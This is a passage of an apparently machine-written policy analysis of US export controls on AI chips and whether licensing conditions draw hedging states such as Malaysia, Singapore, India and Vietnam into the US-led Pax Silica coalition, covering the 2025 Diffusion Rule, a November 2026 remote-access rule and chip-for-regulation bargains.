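# Whether conditional access to AI chips draws hedging states into AI coalitions or pushes them away

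## AI chips, hedging states and the coalitions that want them

Companies train and run artificial intelligence models on advanced AI chips. Most of the designs come from American firms, and the US government uses export controls to decide who abroad may have the chips and what buyers must do to get them. Those conditions matter most to governments that want good relations with both the United States and China. Such a government needs American chips for its data centres, but the conditions may oblige its companies to turn away some of their Chinese customers, investors and trading partners. The conditions could bring it closer to American-led groupings, because comparable chips are hard to get elsewhere, or lead it to seek Chinese suppliers, because it is uncomfortable depending on chips that the US government can withhold.

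### Why a government can set terms on chips

An AI chip is built to multiply large grids of numbers very fast, with thousands of small arithmetic units running at once. Training a leading model takes many thousands of these chips, working together for weeks or months in one or more data centres. The processing capacity they supply is called compute. A country can own or rent compute, and a country with cheap land and power can make a business of renting it to others.

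Only a handful of companies can produce such chips. Nvidia, in California, designs most of them, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all the leading ones. The fast memory that sits beside the processor comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. One company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. In *Pax Silica*, Spain's Elcano Royal Institute calls ASML's position a bottleneck. Newcomers struggle because a leading factory costs tens of billions of dollars and requires know-how that takes decades to build. China makes its own AI chips but has to do so without ASML's best machines.

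The United States claims jurisdiction over a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships to Malaysia, even if the chip never enters the United States, on the grounds that American technology and software went into making it. This claim lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and administers export controls, regulate trade between other countries. BIS can require a licence for a sale, and can refuse the licence or grant it with conditions that still apply if the first buyer wants to resell the chip.

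The usual worry is diversion, the transfer of a controlled chip to a place or user that the supplier's law does not allow. A trading company might order servers for a data centre in one country and send them to another. A server with eight top chips costs several hundred thousand dollars and fits on a pallet, so diversion is lucrative and easy to hide. Sellers and data-centre operators therefore have to screen customers, often under what are called know-your-customer rules. They check who owns each customer as well as who it is, because a firm with an address in Singapore may have a parent in Shenzhen.

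Even when shipments are stopped, a Chinese company can rent time on chips in a Malaysian data centre and send its data there over the internet. Customs officers cannot inspect this use of chips from another country, known as remote access, because no chip crosses a border. A supplier government can respond by making the data-centre operator's supply of chips depend on whom the operator serves, or it can regulate the rental itself, as BIS has done in an interim rule in force since 19 November 2026. These limits reach further into the host country than a ban on resale does. They govern which customers a company may serve on its own premises, under its own country's laws, and they rely on that company or its government to do the checking.

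### What hedging means

Political scientists borrowed the term "hedging" from finance, where an investor takes a second position to offset the risk of the first. Kuik Cheng-Chwee, a Malaysian scholar, developed much of the current concept in *The Essence of Hedging* (2008), a study of how Malaysia and Singapore responded to the rise of China. In Kuik's account, a state hedges when, facing high stakes and an uncertain future, it pursues several policies at once that are meant to have counteracting effects. Some policies earn returns from the rising power, such as trade, investment, membership in shared institutions and a degree of deference. Others are insurance in case that relationship goes wrong, such as keeping other great powers involved in the region and modernising the armed forces without naming an enemy. Kuik's later work put more emphasis on refusing to take sides and wanting a fallback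 position.

Kuik also argued that a state can hedge only if it faces no immediate threat and the great powers' rivalry has not become so complete that smaller states have to choose. If a chip supplier's terms become strict enough to amount to a choice of camp, the second condition no longer holds, and hedging becomes impossible rather than just harder.

Darren Lim and Zack Cooper thought this kind of definition too broad. In *Reassessing Hedging* (2015), they objected that almost every East Asian state trades heavily with China and keeps some security tie with the United States, so nearly all of them count as hedging and the term explains little. Trading with both sides requires no sacrifice and reveals little about a state's alignment. Lim and Cooper would reserve the term for signals that leave real doubt about which great power a state would side with in a conflict. A state that sends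 such signals gives up some of the protection of a clear commitment in exchange for autonomy.

Both accounts distinguish hedging from neutrality, balancing and bandwagoning. A neutral state stays out of the rivals' dispute and avoids commitments to either, while a hedging state makes commitments to both that offset each other. Balancing means building up arms or allies against one power, and bandwagoning means siding with the stronger power and accepting its lead for safety or profit. A hedging state may do a little of each in different fields, but it avoids making either its whole policy. A workable definition of a hedging state is therefore a state that avoids siding fully with either of two rival powers and keeps deliberately offsetting ties with both. The definition includes "deliberately" because of Lim and Cooper's objection, and so excludes a state that merely buys from everyone.

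In December 2025, Singapore signed the founding declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. Simanjuntak (2026) argues in *ASEAN Hedges With Pax Silica* that signing required little sacrifice and helped Singapore avoid overcommitting to China, since its economy leans toward China and its defence policy toward the United States. China is among Singapore's largest trading partners, while American forces use its air and naval bases. In a regional opinion survey, 66.3% of Singaporean respondents said in 2026 that they would pick China over the United States if they had to choose, up from 47.1% a year earlier. Singapore is also listed as a member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a Chinese-led body and part of what Brookings, in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, describes as China's ambition to build an alternative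 structure for AI governance.

This case easily fits Kuik's definition but may not fit Lim and Cooper's, because a government that opens its bases to one power has already shown both powers a good deal about which side it would take. On Lim and Cooper's view, the signature itself would hardly count as evidence, because it required so little sacrifice.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, which Singapore joined, is the clearest current case of an AI coalition, meaning a group of states that coordinates on AI or its supply chain and chooses its members. The US State Department launched the initiative in Washington on 12 December 2025 under Jacob Helberg, its under secretary for economic affairs. It covers the whole AI supply chain, from minerals and energy through chip factories to data centres and models. Members are supposed to depend less on China as a supplier, although the declaration does not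 name China.

Seven countries signed Pax Silica at its launch, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the American technology-policy think tank ITIF: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates followed in January 2026. India signed in New Delhi on 20 February, which Bloomberg Government's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) presented as another sign that India and the United States were resetting ties after a turbulent year. The Philippines joined in April. A large group, including Germany, Argentina, Chile and Kazakhstan, joined around the second summit in late June, and the European Union signed in its own right, as the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) records. Italy signed at the end of July.

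Counts of the membership differ slightly. Simanjuntak gives 24 signatories for June, and ITIF gives 25 for August. The signatures that governments had announced by early December 2026 added up to 26 countries and the EU. The differences probably come from later signings and from whether the EU is counted as a signatory. Malaysia, Brazil, Vietnam and Indonesia are on none of the lists.

Governments can also take part without signing the main declaration. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate joint statement, according to Startmag's *All about Pax Silica, the American anti-China alliance for artificial intelligence*, and Canada attended the first summit as a guest. The Estonian Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026) reports that Estonia became an observer and signed a separate Pax Silica declaration on artificial intelligence on 25 June 2026. ITIF counts 35 countries that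 support another text, the AI Opportunity Statement, which concerns wider access to AI and digital infrastructure. Lithuania's foreign ministry proposed joining the main declaration in a memorandum of 28 August, the Lietuvos Respublikos Vyriausybės kanceliarija's *Pažyma dėl bendradarbiavimo su Jungtinėmis Amerikos Valstijomis* (2026), but Lithuania does not seem to have signed by early December.

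Ten governments formed a smaller group within the larger coalition when they signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. According to the official photograph accompanying *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026), they were the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They proposed five working groups, including one on technology security. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) points out that the signatories left open how they would carry any of this out. The State Department had announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times, a little-known outlet, went through the funding records but could not establish how much of that sum Congress had appropriated or the department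 had spent.

The main declaration states a political direction but places no legal obligations on the governments that sign it. Ng (2025), in *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain*, called the text non-binding when Singapore signed it. In the December 2025 version, which appears in full in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, signatories speak of coordinating the enforcement of their policies to keep sensitive technology away from "countries or entities of concern", and say they seek to build and use only trusted networks and data centres. A government that took those two passages literally would find it awkward to let a Chinese cloud company expand on its territory.

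The Lithuanian government's website carries a milder version of the *Pax Silica Declaration* than the December text. It omits the references to President Trump and to "countries or entities of concern", aims to reduce "excessive" rather than "coercive" dependencies, and calls for cooperation on enforcement rather than coordination. It is unclear which governments signed which version. All these changes make the declaration less awkward for a state with large Chinese interests to sign, so a signature alone is weaker evidence of a turn away from China.

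Both versions of the Pax Silica declaration say that signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. This commits them to try, but the text sets no quantity or date and does not define a trusted partner. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) nonetheless saw it as a reversal of the AI Diffusion Rule, an earlier American scheme that sorted countries into tiers for access to chips and that the US government rescinded in May 2025. Carnegie noted in March that the new offer carried no licensing requirement "yet". The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* mentions "concierge" services for signatories that want to buy American AI products. But the State Department runs Pax Silica and the Commerce Department issues export licences, and nothing in the declaration obliges Commerce to approve sales to signatories.

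Startmag, citing the news site Euractiv, reports that EU members, especially in the east, asked for guarantees on the flow of AI chips before the EU agreed to join Pax Silica. ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* warns that the initiative will lose its point if partners see no clear benefits, and says it has produced few tangible results so far.

### Compliance, accession and alignment

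Commentators tend to report that a country has "moved towards Washington" when it tightens its chip rules or signs a declaration. That phrase can mean three different things, and a state can do any of them without the others.

Compliance means doing what the supplier asks on screening and chip security, whether or not the state joins a coalition. By this measure, conditional access has drawn a state in if its government starts requiring permits to re-export chips, inspecting data centres, prosecuting smugglers or making operators identify their customers. It has pushed the state away if the government stops sharing information with American investigators, forbids its companies to hand over customer records, or lets a known diversion route keep operating. Laws are a poor guide to compliance because a ministry can announce a permit system and never check a shipment. Company behaviour can also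 mislead, since a data-centre operator that fears losing its supply of Nvidia chips may screen its tenants thoroughly while its government does nothing.

Accession, or formally joining a coalition, is easy to observe because it has a date, but a state's absence is harder to interpret. Indonesia was never a member of Pax Silica, so its absence does not show that chip terms repelled it. Evidence that the terms pushed a state away would be a withdrawal, a decision to join a rival body instead, or a refused invitation where the government cited the terms as its reason. Simanjuntak notes that Malaysia and Indonesia preferred bilateral trade agreements with the United States, signed in October 2025 and February 2026, and reads this as a way to get much of the same economic benefit without formal alignment. That looks more like bargaining over the form of the relationship than like rejection.

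Alignment is a wider shift of policy towards one power, visible in reduced dealings with its rival. It is the slowest of these changes and the one strategists care about most. A state aligning with the United States removes Chinese equipment from its networks, turns down Chinese investment in data centres and keeps Chinese models out of government offices. It makes such changes in several fields over several years. A state moving towards China buys more Chinese chips and cloud services and gives Chinese firms a larger part in its national AI plans. A single contract with either power is weak evidence of alignment, because hedging states sign such contracts too.

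Compliance with American chip conditions and accession to a coalition can be expected to move in opposite directions, partly because they burden different people. Compliance falls to customs officers and data-centre companies, who can work quietly. Accession exposes a president or prime minister to opponents at home and to displeasure in Beijing. Exporters lose Chinese customers if their government aligns with the United States. A government that is short of chips but nervous about China might therefore enforce every American condition and refuse to sign anything. Another might sign a non-binding text for the goodwill and enforce very little.

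In Kuik's account, hedging consists of counteracting measures, so a concession to one power creates a need to offset it. A state that agrees to screen Chinese customers may welcome a Chinese cloud investment in the same year, partly because of that concession. The policy would then look like a success to an observer who tracked only compliance, but a failure to one who tracked only alignment.

It is also hard to tell why a state joined a coalition. India signed during a general repair of relations with the United States, and the Philippines got a 4,000-acre industrial zone out of joining. Chips may have had little to do with either decision. Crediting conditional access with drawing a state in requires some sign that access to chips figured in its choice, as it did in the EU's negotiations.

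### The six states

Malaysia, Singapore, India, Brazil, Vietnam and Indonesia all keep substantial ties with both powers, though Lim and Cooper's test might exclude Singapore and also India, which has a live border dispute with China. These states already belong to different formal groupings. BRICS, named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, is a grouping of large non-Western economies that also admits "partner countries" below full membership. India belongs to both BRICS and Pax Silica.

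The last column of the table shows operating data-centre capacity in megawatts, the electric power that the computers can draw. The figures are rough orders of magnitude for 2024–25, and the industry has grown quickly since then. Most of that capacity housed ordinary servers rather than AI chips.

| State | Pax Silica (December 2026) | BRICS | Data-centre capacity, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Not a signatory | Partner country | Hundreds of megawatts, growing fast in Johor |
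| Singapore | Signatory since December 2025 | None | About 1,400 megawatts |
| India | Signatory since February 2026 | Founding member | Above 1,000 megawatts |
| Brazil | Not a signatory | Founding member | Hundreds of megawatts |
| Vietnam | Not a signatory | Partner country | Low hundreds of megawatts at most |
| Indonesia | Not a signatory | Member since January 2025 | Hundreds of megawatts |

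## What the United States asks in exchange for chips

Before October 2023, a company in any of the six states could buy the best American AI chips without an American licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had introduced controls on such chips a year earlier, but it aimed them at China and at companies on a blacklist called the Entity List. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the licence requirement to more countries and to some buyers based on who owned them.

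### Licences by country and by owner

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts countries into lettered groups. In October 2023 it began to require a licence for shipments of advanced chips to three of them: D:1 (countries that raise national-security concerns), D:4 (missile-technology concerns) and D:5 (countries under an American arms embargo, including China). Vietnam was in D:1, while Malaysia, Singapore, India, Brazil and Indonesia were in none of the three.

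BIS also began to require a licence for sales anywhere in the world to firms whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. The Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen company therefore needed a licence for chips that a Singaporean-owned firm could order without one. The seller applies for the licence, the buyer explains who owns it and what it wants the chips for, and BIS decides with other departments. The host government has no formal part in the decision.

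BIS defines advanced chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), its measure of computing power. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. The strictest controls apply to chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and to chips with a lower TPP if they pack their computing power into a small area. Because TPP can be added up across a server, a building or a country, BIS came to use it for quotas.

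These rules did not cover remote access. BIS had concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, and it repeated that view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

### Validated data centres

In October 2024 BIS opened its existing validated end-user scheme to data centres in countries where AI chips needed a licence, except those in D:5. Under the scheme, BIS vets a buyer once, and suppliers may then ship to that buyer without a separate licence for each shipment. An operator in Vietnam could benefit from this, but one in Malaysia or India had little reason to apply because it needed no licence at the time.

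The Bureau of Industry and Security published a detailed list of conditions when it revised the scheme in January 2025. Server rooms may not have windows, and the operator must either keep guards on patrol at all hours or install an intrusion alarm that brings a response within 15 minutes. Computer security must match the standard that the US government sets for its own most sensitive cloud services, and an accredited outside assessor must confirm this every year. The operator must vet everyone with access to the site or its systems. It should exclude people who have worked for the Chinese government, armed forces or intelligence services, and look more closely at anyone who has worked for a Chinese company.

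The operator must also check its customers continuously and may not pass chips to Chinese firms or let Chinese military and intelligence bodies use them. Neither the operator nor its parents and subsidiaries may have ties to "military end users", a category that covers the armed forces of China and several other states and the companies that support them. A joint research agreement counts as a tie. The operator must report to BIS twice a year how many chips it has and where they are, keep its records for five years, and cooperate when BIS audits them.

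An approved operator also has to show that it no longer depends on AI chips or advanced networking equipment from Chinese companies, or on equipment that American telecoms regulators have blacklisted. It must tell the US government about joint ventures with Chinese firms and about Chinese shareholdings, except for very small stakes in some listed companies. These demands go well beyond keeping chips from unauthorized users. A firm that met them would have cut its Chinese suppliers out of its AI business, which is a small-scale form of alignment with the United States, even if the firm's government had changed no policy.

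In return, the operator could plan a large data centre without wondering whether each shipment would be approved. BIS and other US agencies decide who qualifies, and BIS can withdraw the status from an operator that breaks the conditions.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration turned these arrangements into a worldwide system in its last week in office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to export advanced chips to any destination, but exempted or favoured some destinations. Commentators described the result as three tiers.

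The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Britain, Germany and Australia. Companies from those places could generally buy chips without a licence once they certified that they would follow certain rules. The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the D:5 countries, for which BIS would refuse licences by default. All other countries, including all six hedging states, were in the middle tier. India and Singapore got the same terms as Vietnam, despite their defence ties with Washington.

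A buyer in a middle-tier country could get chips in several ways. The table's last column gives each allowance in H100s, at 15,824 TPP per chip.

| Route | What BIS required | Allowance in TPP | In H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | Buyer certifies its total for the year; seller notifies BIS | 26.9 million per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licence | Seller applies, with a firm purchase order | 790 million per country for 2025–27 | 49,900 |
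| Ordinary licence, after assurances | Buyer's government also commits itself to protecting the chips | Up to 1,580 million per country | 99,800 |
| National validated end user | Operator meets the security conditions; its government has an arrangement with the United States | 633 million per company per country in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |

Several of these allowances equal round numbers of H100s, which suggests that BIS had that chip in mind when it set them. BIS would presume approval of ordinary licences until a country reached its ceiling, and refuse them after that. Small orders and validated operators' chips did not count towards the ceiling.

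If a government signed assurances that satisfied Washington, the State and Commerce departments could as much as double its country's ceiling. The validated route allowed far more chips, because one approved company could eventually hold more than six times the entire country's basic allowance, and several companies could qualify at once. BIS would validate a local operator only if its government had an arrangement with the United States, and could withdraw the status if either government ended the arrangement. Neither route required a government to join a coalition. BIS wrote that the ceilings would "encourage such entities to meet the conditions" for validation, so it intended the limits as an inducement.

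A host country could also get chips through foreign companies. An operator from the top tier could apply for a universal status, valid in most of the world, if it kept at least three-quarters of its AI computing power in top-tier countries and no more than 7% in any one country outside them. American operators had to keep at least half at home. Seven per cent of the AI computing power of a company like Microsoft would be a very large data centre by Malaysian standards. But Microsoft would own the chips, and a government that wanted its own companies to own them would still have had to deal with Washington.

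Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) reports that the decision followed protests from industry and American partners. Washington's most clearly specified offer to hedging states was therefore never tested. No country reached the ceiling, and no hedging state had to decide whether a doubled allowance was worth signing an agreement.

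### Sales packages and private deals

For the next year and a half, the Trump administration had no general scheme. BIS had promised a replacement but had not decided what it would contain, and Morrison Foerster notes that companies could not be sure which parts of the old rule still reflected official policy. The October 2023 licence requirements for D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries and for Chinese-owned buyers remained the minimum in practice. Beyond those requirements, the administration negotiated with governments one at a time. The United Arab Emirates obtained preferential terms, and some countries accepted clauses on export controls in their trade agreements.

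The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025, was meant to promote AI exports rather than ration them. The Commerce Department invites groups of American companies to assemble packages of chips, data-centre equipment, AI models, security and applications, and to propose countries to sell them to. If Commerce selects a package, its sellers can get help from American diplomats and government lenders. The foreign buyer gets a complete system, possibly on easier credit, and in practice commits itself to American suppliers for several parts of that system. The buyer is not guaranteed chips, because the order leaves export controls in force and the sellers still need any licences those controls require.

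Officials considered basing the rules on quantities again. Press reports in March 2026 described a Commerce Department draft that would have made the largest shipments depend on commitments by the buyer's government, possibly including investment in the United States. That would have revived the bargain of the Diffusion Rule with greater demands on the buyer's government. The draft did not become a rule. In May 2026 BIS issued guidance on buyers whose parent companies are Chinese. Such buyers had needed a licence since October 2023, wherever they were located.

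Meanwhile, the United States eased its terms for China itself in one respect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in the Federal Register in January, replaced a presumption of denial for exports of certain chips to China and Macau with case-by-case review. The conditions include a cap on shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the volume that American customers receive. The Chinese buyer must also screen its own customers to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. A data-centre company in Johor might reasonably object to turning away a Chinese tenant that could apply to buy some of the same chips at home.

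### The November 2026 rule

BIS released its new rule on 16 November 2026, the day President Trump left for Asia to meet Xi Jinping. The rule took effect when it was published three days later. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department was under pressure over chip smuggling at the time of the release.

The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the remote-access rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). (The title reflects an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage.) A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written, Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas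 data centres*. BIS imposed the rule without the usual public consultation beforehand. It relied on powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, as Johnson (2026) explains in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

The rule has two main requirements, and a data centre in Malaysia or Brazil may face both.

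#### Serving Chinese customers

The first requirement applies worldwide. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to a company headquartered, or with its ultimate parent, in Macau or a D:5 country. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as more than 12,000,000 TPP. BIS will review applications case by case. "Knowledge" in American export law includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement simply by not asking who will use the computing power.

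BIS still holds that renting out computing power is not an export. It regulates the chip instead, and makes the licence depend on who will use it. The requirement still applies after the sale. Suppose a Malaysian company bought its chips in 2025, when it needed no licence, and takes on a large Chinese tenant in 2027. The company must then apply for an American licence for the change of use, even if someone else imported the chips. Operators, exporters and foreign chip factories must all check who owns their customers, directly and indirectly.

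BIS adds together data centres that share resources and balance their workloads as one system, so an operator gains nothing by splitting a tenant between them. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest. The rule's introduction is less clear about whether BIS would also add tenants together, which matters greatly to an operator with ten small Chinese customers. One passage refers to computing power supplied to "an entity" and another to "companies".

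BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that ranks products in an online shop or videos in a social media feed, because it did not consider them the same kind of security threat. A Chinese shopping company can therefore keep renting chips in Singapore to sort its catalogue. But the same chips can train a language model, so an operator that relies on the exemption needs a way to tell which its tenant is doing. Many operators rent out bare machines and do not check what runs on them.

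A data centre that was already above the threshold when BIS published the rule has 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If it continues without one, it may "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims about the legal status of such earlier arrangements open to challenge. Operators could cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions in their defence.

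#### Buying chips in five named countries

The second requirement depends on where the chips are going, whether or not the customer is Chinese. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS says present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The requirement also covers transfers within each country, so one Malaysian company needs an American licence to sell its servers to another. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Shipments already on their way had a 30-day grace period if they met certain conditions.

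Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need this licence, provided that the supplier reports the transactions. Stan says these reports are monthly. Amazon and Google can therefore keep equipping their data centres in Singapore while a Singaporean competitor waits for a decision from Washington. BIS limited this exclusion to the five-country licence, so an American cloud company that rents a large cluster to a Chinese firm is still subject to the worldwide requirement. The Diffusion Rule also favoured American operators, but it gave local ones a published route to hundreds of thousands of chips.

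A smaller change affects chip design companies in countries where AI chips need a licence. When such a company sends an advanced design to a factory like TSMC's, the factory must presume that the product is a controlled data-centre chip unless it can show otherwise. BIS now accepts fewer ways of showing this, which could slow Malaysian or Singaporean design firms that have never run a data centre or rented one to a Chinese customer.

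### What the threshold amounts to

Twelve million TPP is a small cluster by current standards. At 15,824 TPP per chip, it equals about 758 H100s, or some 95 servers of eight chips each. Those servers would draw about one megawatt, while Malaysia's data centres have a capacity of several hundred. Almost any cluster that a Chinese developer would rent to train a serious language model would exceed the threshold.

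The number of chips it takes to reach the threshold also falls with each new generation, because BIS set the threshold in TPP. The table shows the same calculation for two later Nvidia chips, using the company's published speeds, and compares the threshold with the 2025 country ceiling.

| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Chips within 12 million TPP | Chips within 790 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
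| H100 (2022) | 15,824 | 758 | 49,900 |
| B200 (2024) | 36,000 | 333 | 21,900 |
| Blackwell Ultra (2025) | 60,000 | 200 | 13,200 |

Nvidia sells Blackwell Ultra chips in racks of 72, so the threshold is now less than three racks. At the speeds Nvidia announced for its next generation, Rubin, it would be roughly one rack. Unless BIS raises the figure, a rule it presented as a limit on training advanced models will increasingly apply to companies that rent chips just to run finished ones. BIS may intend that, since it mentions running models as well as training them. Morrison Foerster singles out the threshold as something companies should consider commenting on.

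The two right-hand columns measure different things. The 2025 ceiling limited a country's total imports under ordinary licences over three years, whoever the customers were. The 2026 threshold applies to what a data centre supplies to Chinese customers, and BIS has set no total for the country. If BIS grants the licences, a Malaysian operator with no Chinese customers could in principle import far more chips than the Diffusion Rule would have allowed it, but the operator has no published figure to plan around.

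### Vietnam and India

Vietnam and India are not among the five countries that BIS named, and their positions are very different. Morrison Foerster reports that the new rule restores the earlier licence requirements for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Vietnam has long been in D:1, and its leaders have repeatedly asked Washington to remove it. While it remains there, advanced chips for Vietnam need a licence, much as they have since October 2023. Vietnam may be worse off than Malaysia in one way, because BIS described the exclusion for American-owned buyers as part of the five-country requirement. If the exclusion applies only to those five countries, an American cloud company could equip a data centre in Johor without a licence but would need one in Hanoi.

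India is in none of the three D groups. Since 2018 it has been in A:5, a group of close partners that get easier terms for many sensitive goods. With the Diffusion Rule formally gone, a supplier needs no licence to send advanced chips to an Indian-owned company merely because the company is in India. The worldwide requirement still applies, so an Indian data centre with a large Chinese tenant is in the same position as one in Malaysia. The Secretary of Commerce could also add India to the list of named countries later.

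| State | From October 2023 | AI Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | From 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | No licence for the country | Middle tier, with ceiling | Licence, except for US-owned buyers |
| Singapore | No licence for the country | Middle tier, with ceiling | Licence, except for US-owned buyers |
| Indonesia | No licence for the country | Middle tier, with ceiling | Licence, except for US-owned buyers |
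| Brazil | No licence for the country | Middle tier, with ceiling | Licence, except for US-owned buyers |
| Vietnam | Licence (group D:1) | Middle tier, with ceiling | Licence, while it remains in D:1 |
| India | No licence for the country | Middle tier, with ceiling | No licence for the country |

Chinese-owned buyers in all six states have needed a licence throughout the period. The worldwide requirement for data centres with large Chinese customers now applies there too.

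### From an offer to governments to a duty on firms

BIS worked out the Diffusion Rule over a year with the Defense, Energy and State departments and the intelligence agencies, and its chip ceilings did not depend on any foreign government's consent. But each middle-tier government could choose whether to sign assurances and get more chips or stay out and live within the ceiling. The rule stated in advance how many more chips a government would get by signing.

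In November 2026 BIS addressed its demands to companies. A data-centre operator in Johor or São Paulo must investigate its customers, count the computing power it supplies to them and apply for licences, whatever its government thinks. BIS's summary of the rule treats governments mainly as possible offenders. Commerce will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may restrict their exports to the United States, require new licences for chips, downgrade their status in the export-control system or blacklist the firms involved. The summary mentions no assurance that a government could give to get its country off the list, and no larger allowance for a government that polices its data centres well.

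Governments can still bargain, because BIS will judge data-centre applications one by one and the Secretary of Commerce has wide discretion over which countries to add. A government with something to offer could presumably win quicker approvals for its companies, but it would have to negotiate privately and without knowing what its neighbours had obtained. That makes a concession harder for a hedging government to defend at home, because it cannot cite a published benefit received in return. On the other hand, a government can now leave the screening to its companies and tell Beijing, accurately, that it has agreed to nothing.

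## When outside pressure leads states to comply

In 2024, while BIS was still drafting the Diffusion Rule, two researchers proposed a larger bargain over the same advanced chips. Only governments that agreed to regulate dangerous AI systems would be able to buy them. Political scientists have studied similar bargains over aid, trade and EU membership. They found that outside pressure sometimes changes what governments do, but much less reliably than the wealth and power of the outsiders would suggest.

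### Recruiting members with chips

*Chips for Peace*, by the legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe (2024), takes its idea from President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which set out to promote nuclear energy while limiting its dangers. It proposes a coalition of states that would regulate their most capable AI systems to prevent catastrophes and share the benefits of AI with countries that would otherwise miss out. Members would also coordinate export controls so that non-members could not undercut these two commitments. They could expel a state that broke the rules, which would cut it off from advanced chips and models.

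O'Keefe included benefit-sharing partly to compensate countries for the costs of adopting regulation and export controls. A member might receive cheap access to AI models, computing capacity to run them, help in adapting them to local needs, or cash. The offer would have to be generous, since China may provide technology with fewer conditions. But O'Keefe also thought a generous offer was risky, because a state could collect chips and models, leave the agreement and keep them.

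Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposed a version closer to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose parties export nuclear material only to countries that accept international safeguards. Under this Secure Chips Agreement, described in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024), a new international agency would set standards and check whether each country's AI regulation met them. Members would not export large quantities of the best chips to a country that failed, though it could try again after changing its rules. Belfield expects chip-producing states to cooperate because they would not want to supply a "compute haven", a country that attracts AI developers with lax rules.

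For either scheme to work, chips have to be valuable, hard to replace and possible to withhold, and members have to be able to check one another's conduct. Belfield has good evidence that chips are hard to replace. Many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control. The chip companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a few governments could run the scheme. O'Keefe accepts that an independent Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken the scheme unless China joined.

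The effect of withholding chips is harder to judge, because it depends on how the buyer uses them. Belfield argues that nobody can stockpile advanced chips for long, because new generations soon make them uncompetitive. That is true for a company training leading models, but a ministry that runs a finished model to answer citizens' questions can keep using old chips for years, so a threat to stop future sales would worry it much less.

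To verify compliance, Belfield suggests a registry that gives every chip its own identity, random audits, and a way of estimating a chip's location from how long it takes to respond to a signal. Later chips might stop working without a regularly renewed digital certificate. These methods are better suited to detecting diversion than remote access, since a chip in Johor may be where its owner said it would be and still be serving a prohibited customer. O'Keefe doubts that anyone yet knows how to monitor such an agreement at a cost that members would accept.

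A recruit must also believe that complying will bring chips and that the supply will continue. O'Keefe touches on this when he suggests procedures to restrain the most powerful members from acting alone. The Diffusion Rule shows why this matters. A week before the compliance deadline, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that the Trump administration intended to repeal the rule but had reportedly not made a final decision. The rule was abandoned, so a government that had spent the preceding months preparing assurances would have gained nothing from that work.

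### Leverage and linkage

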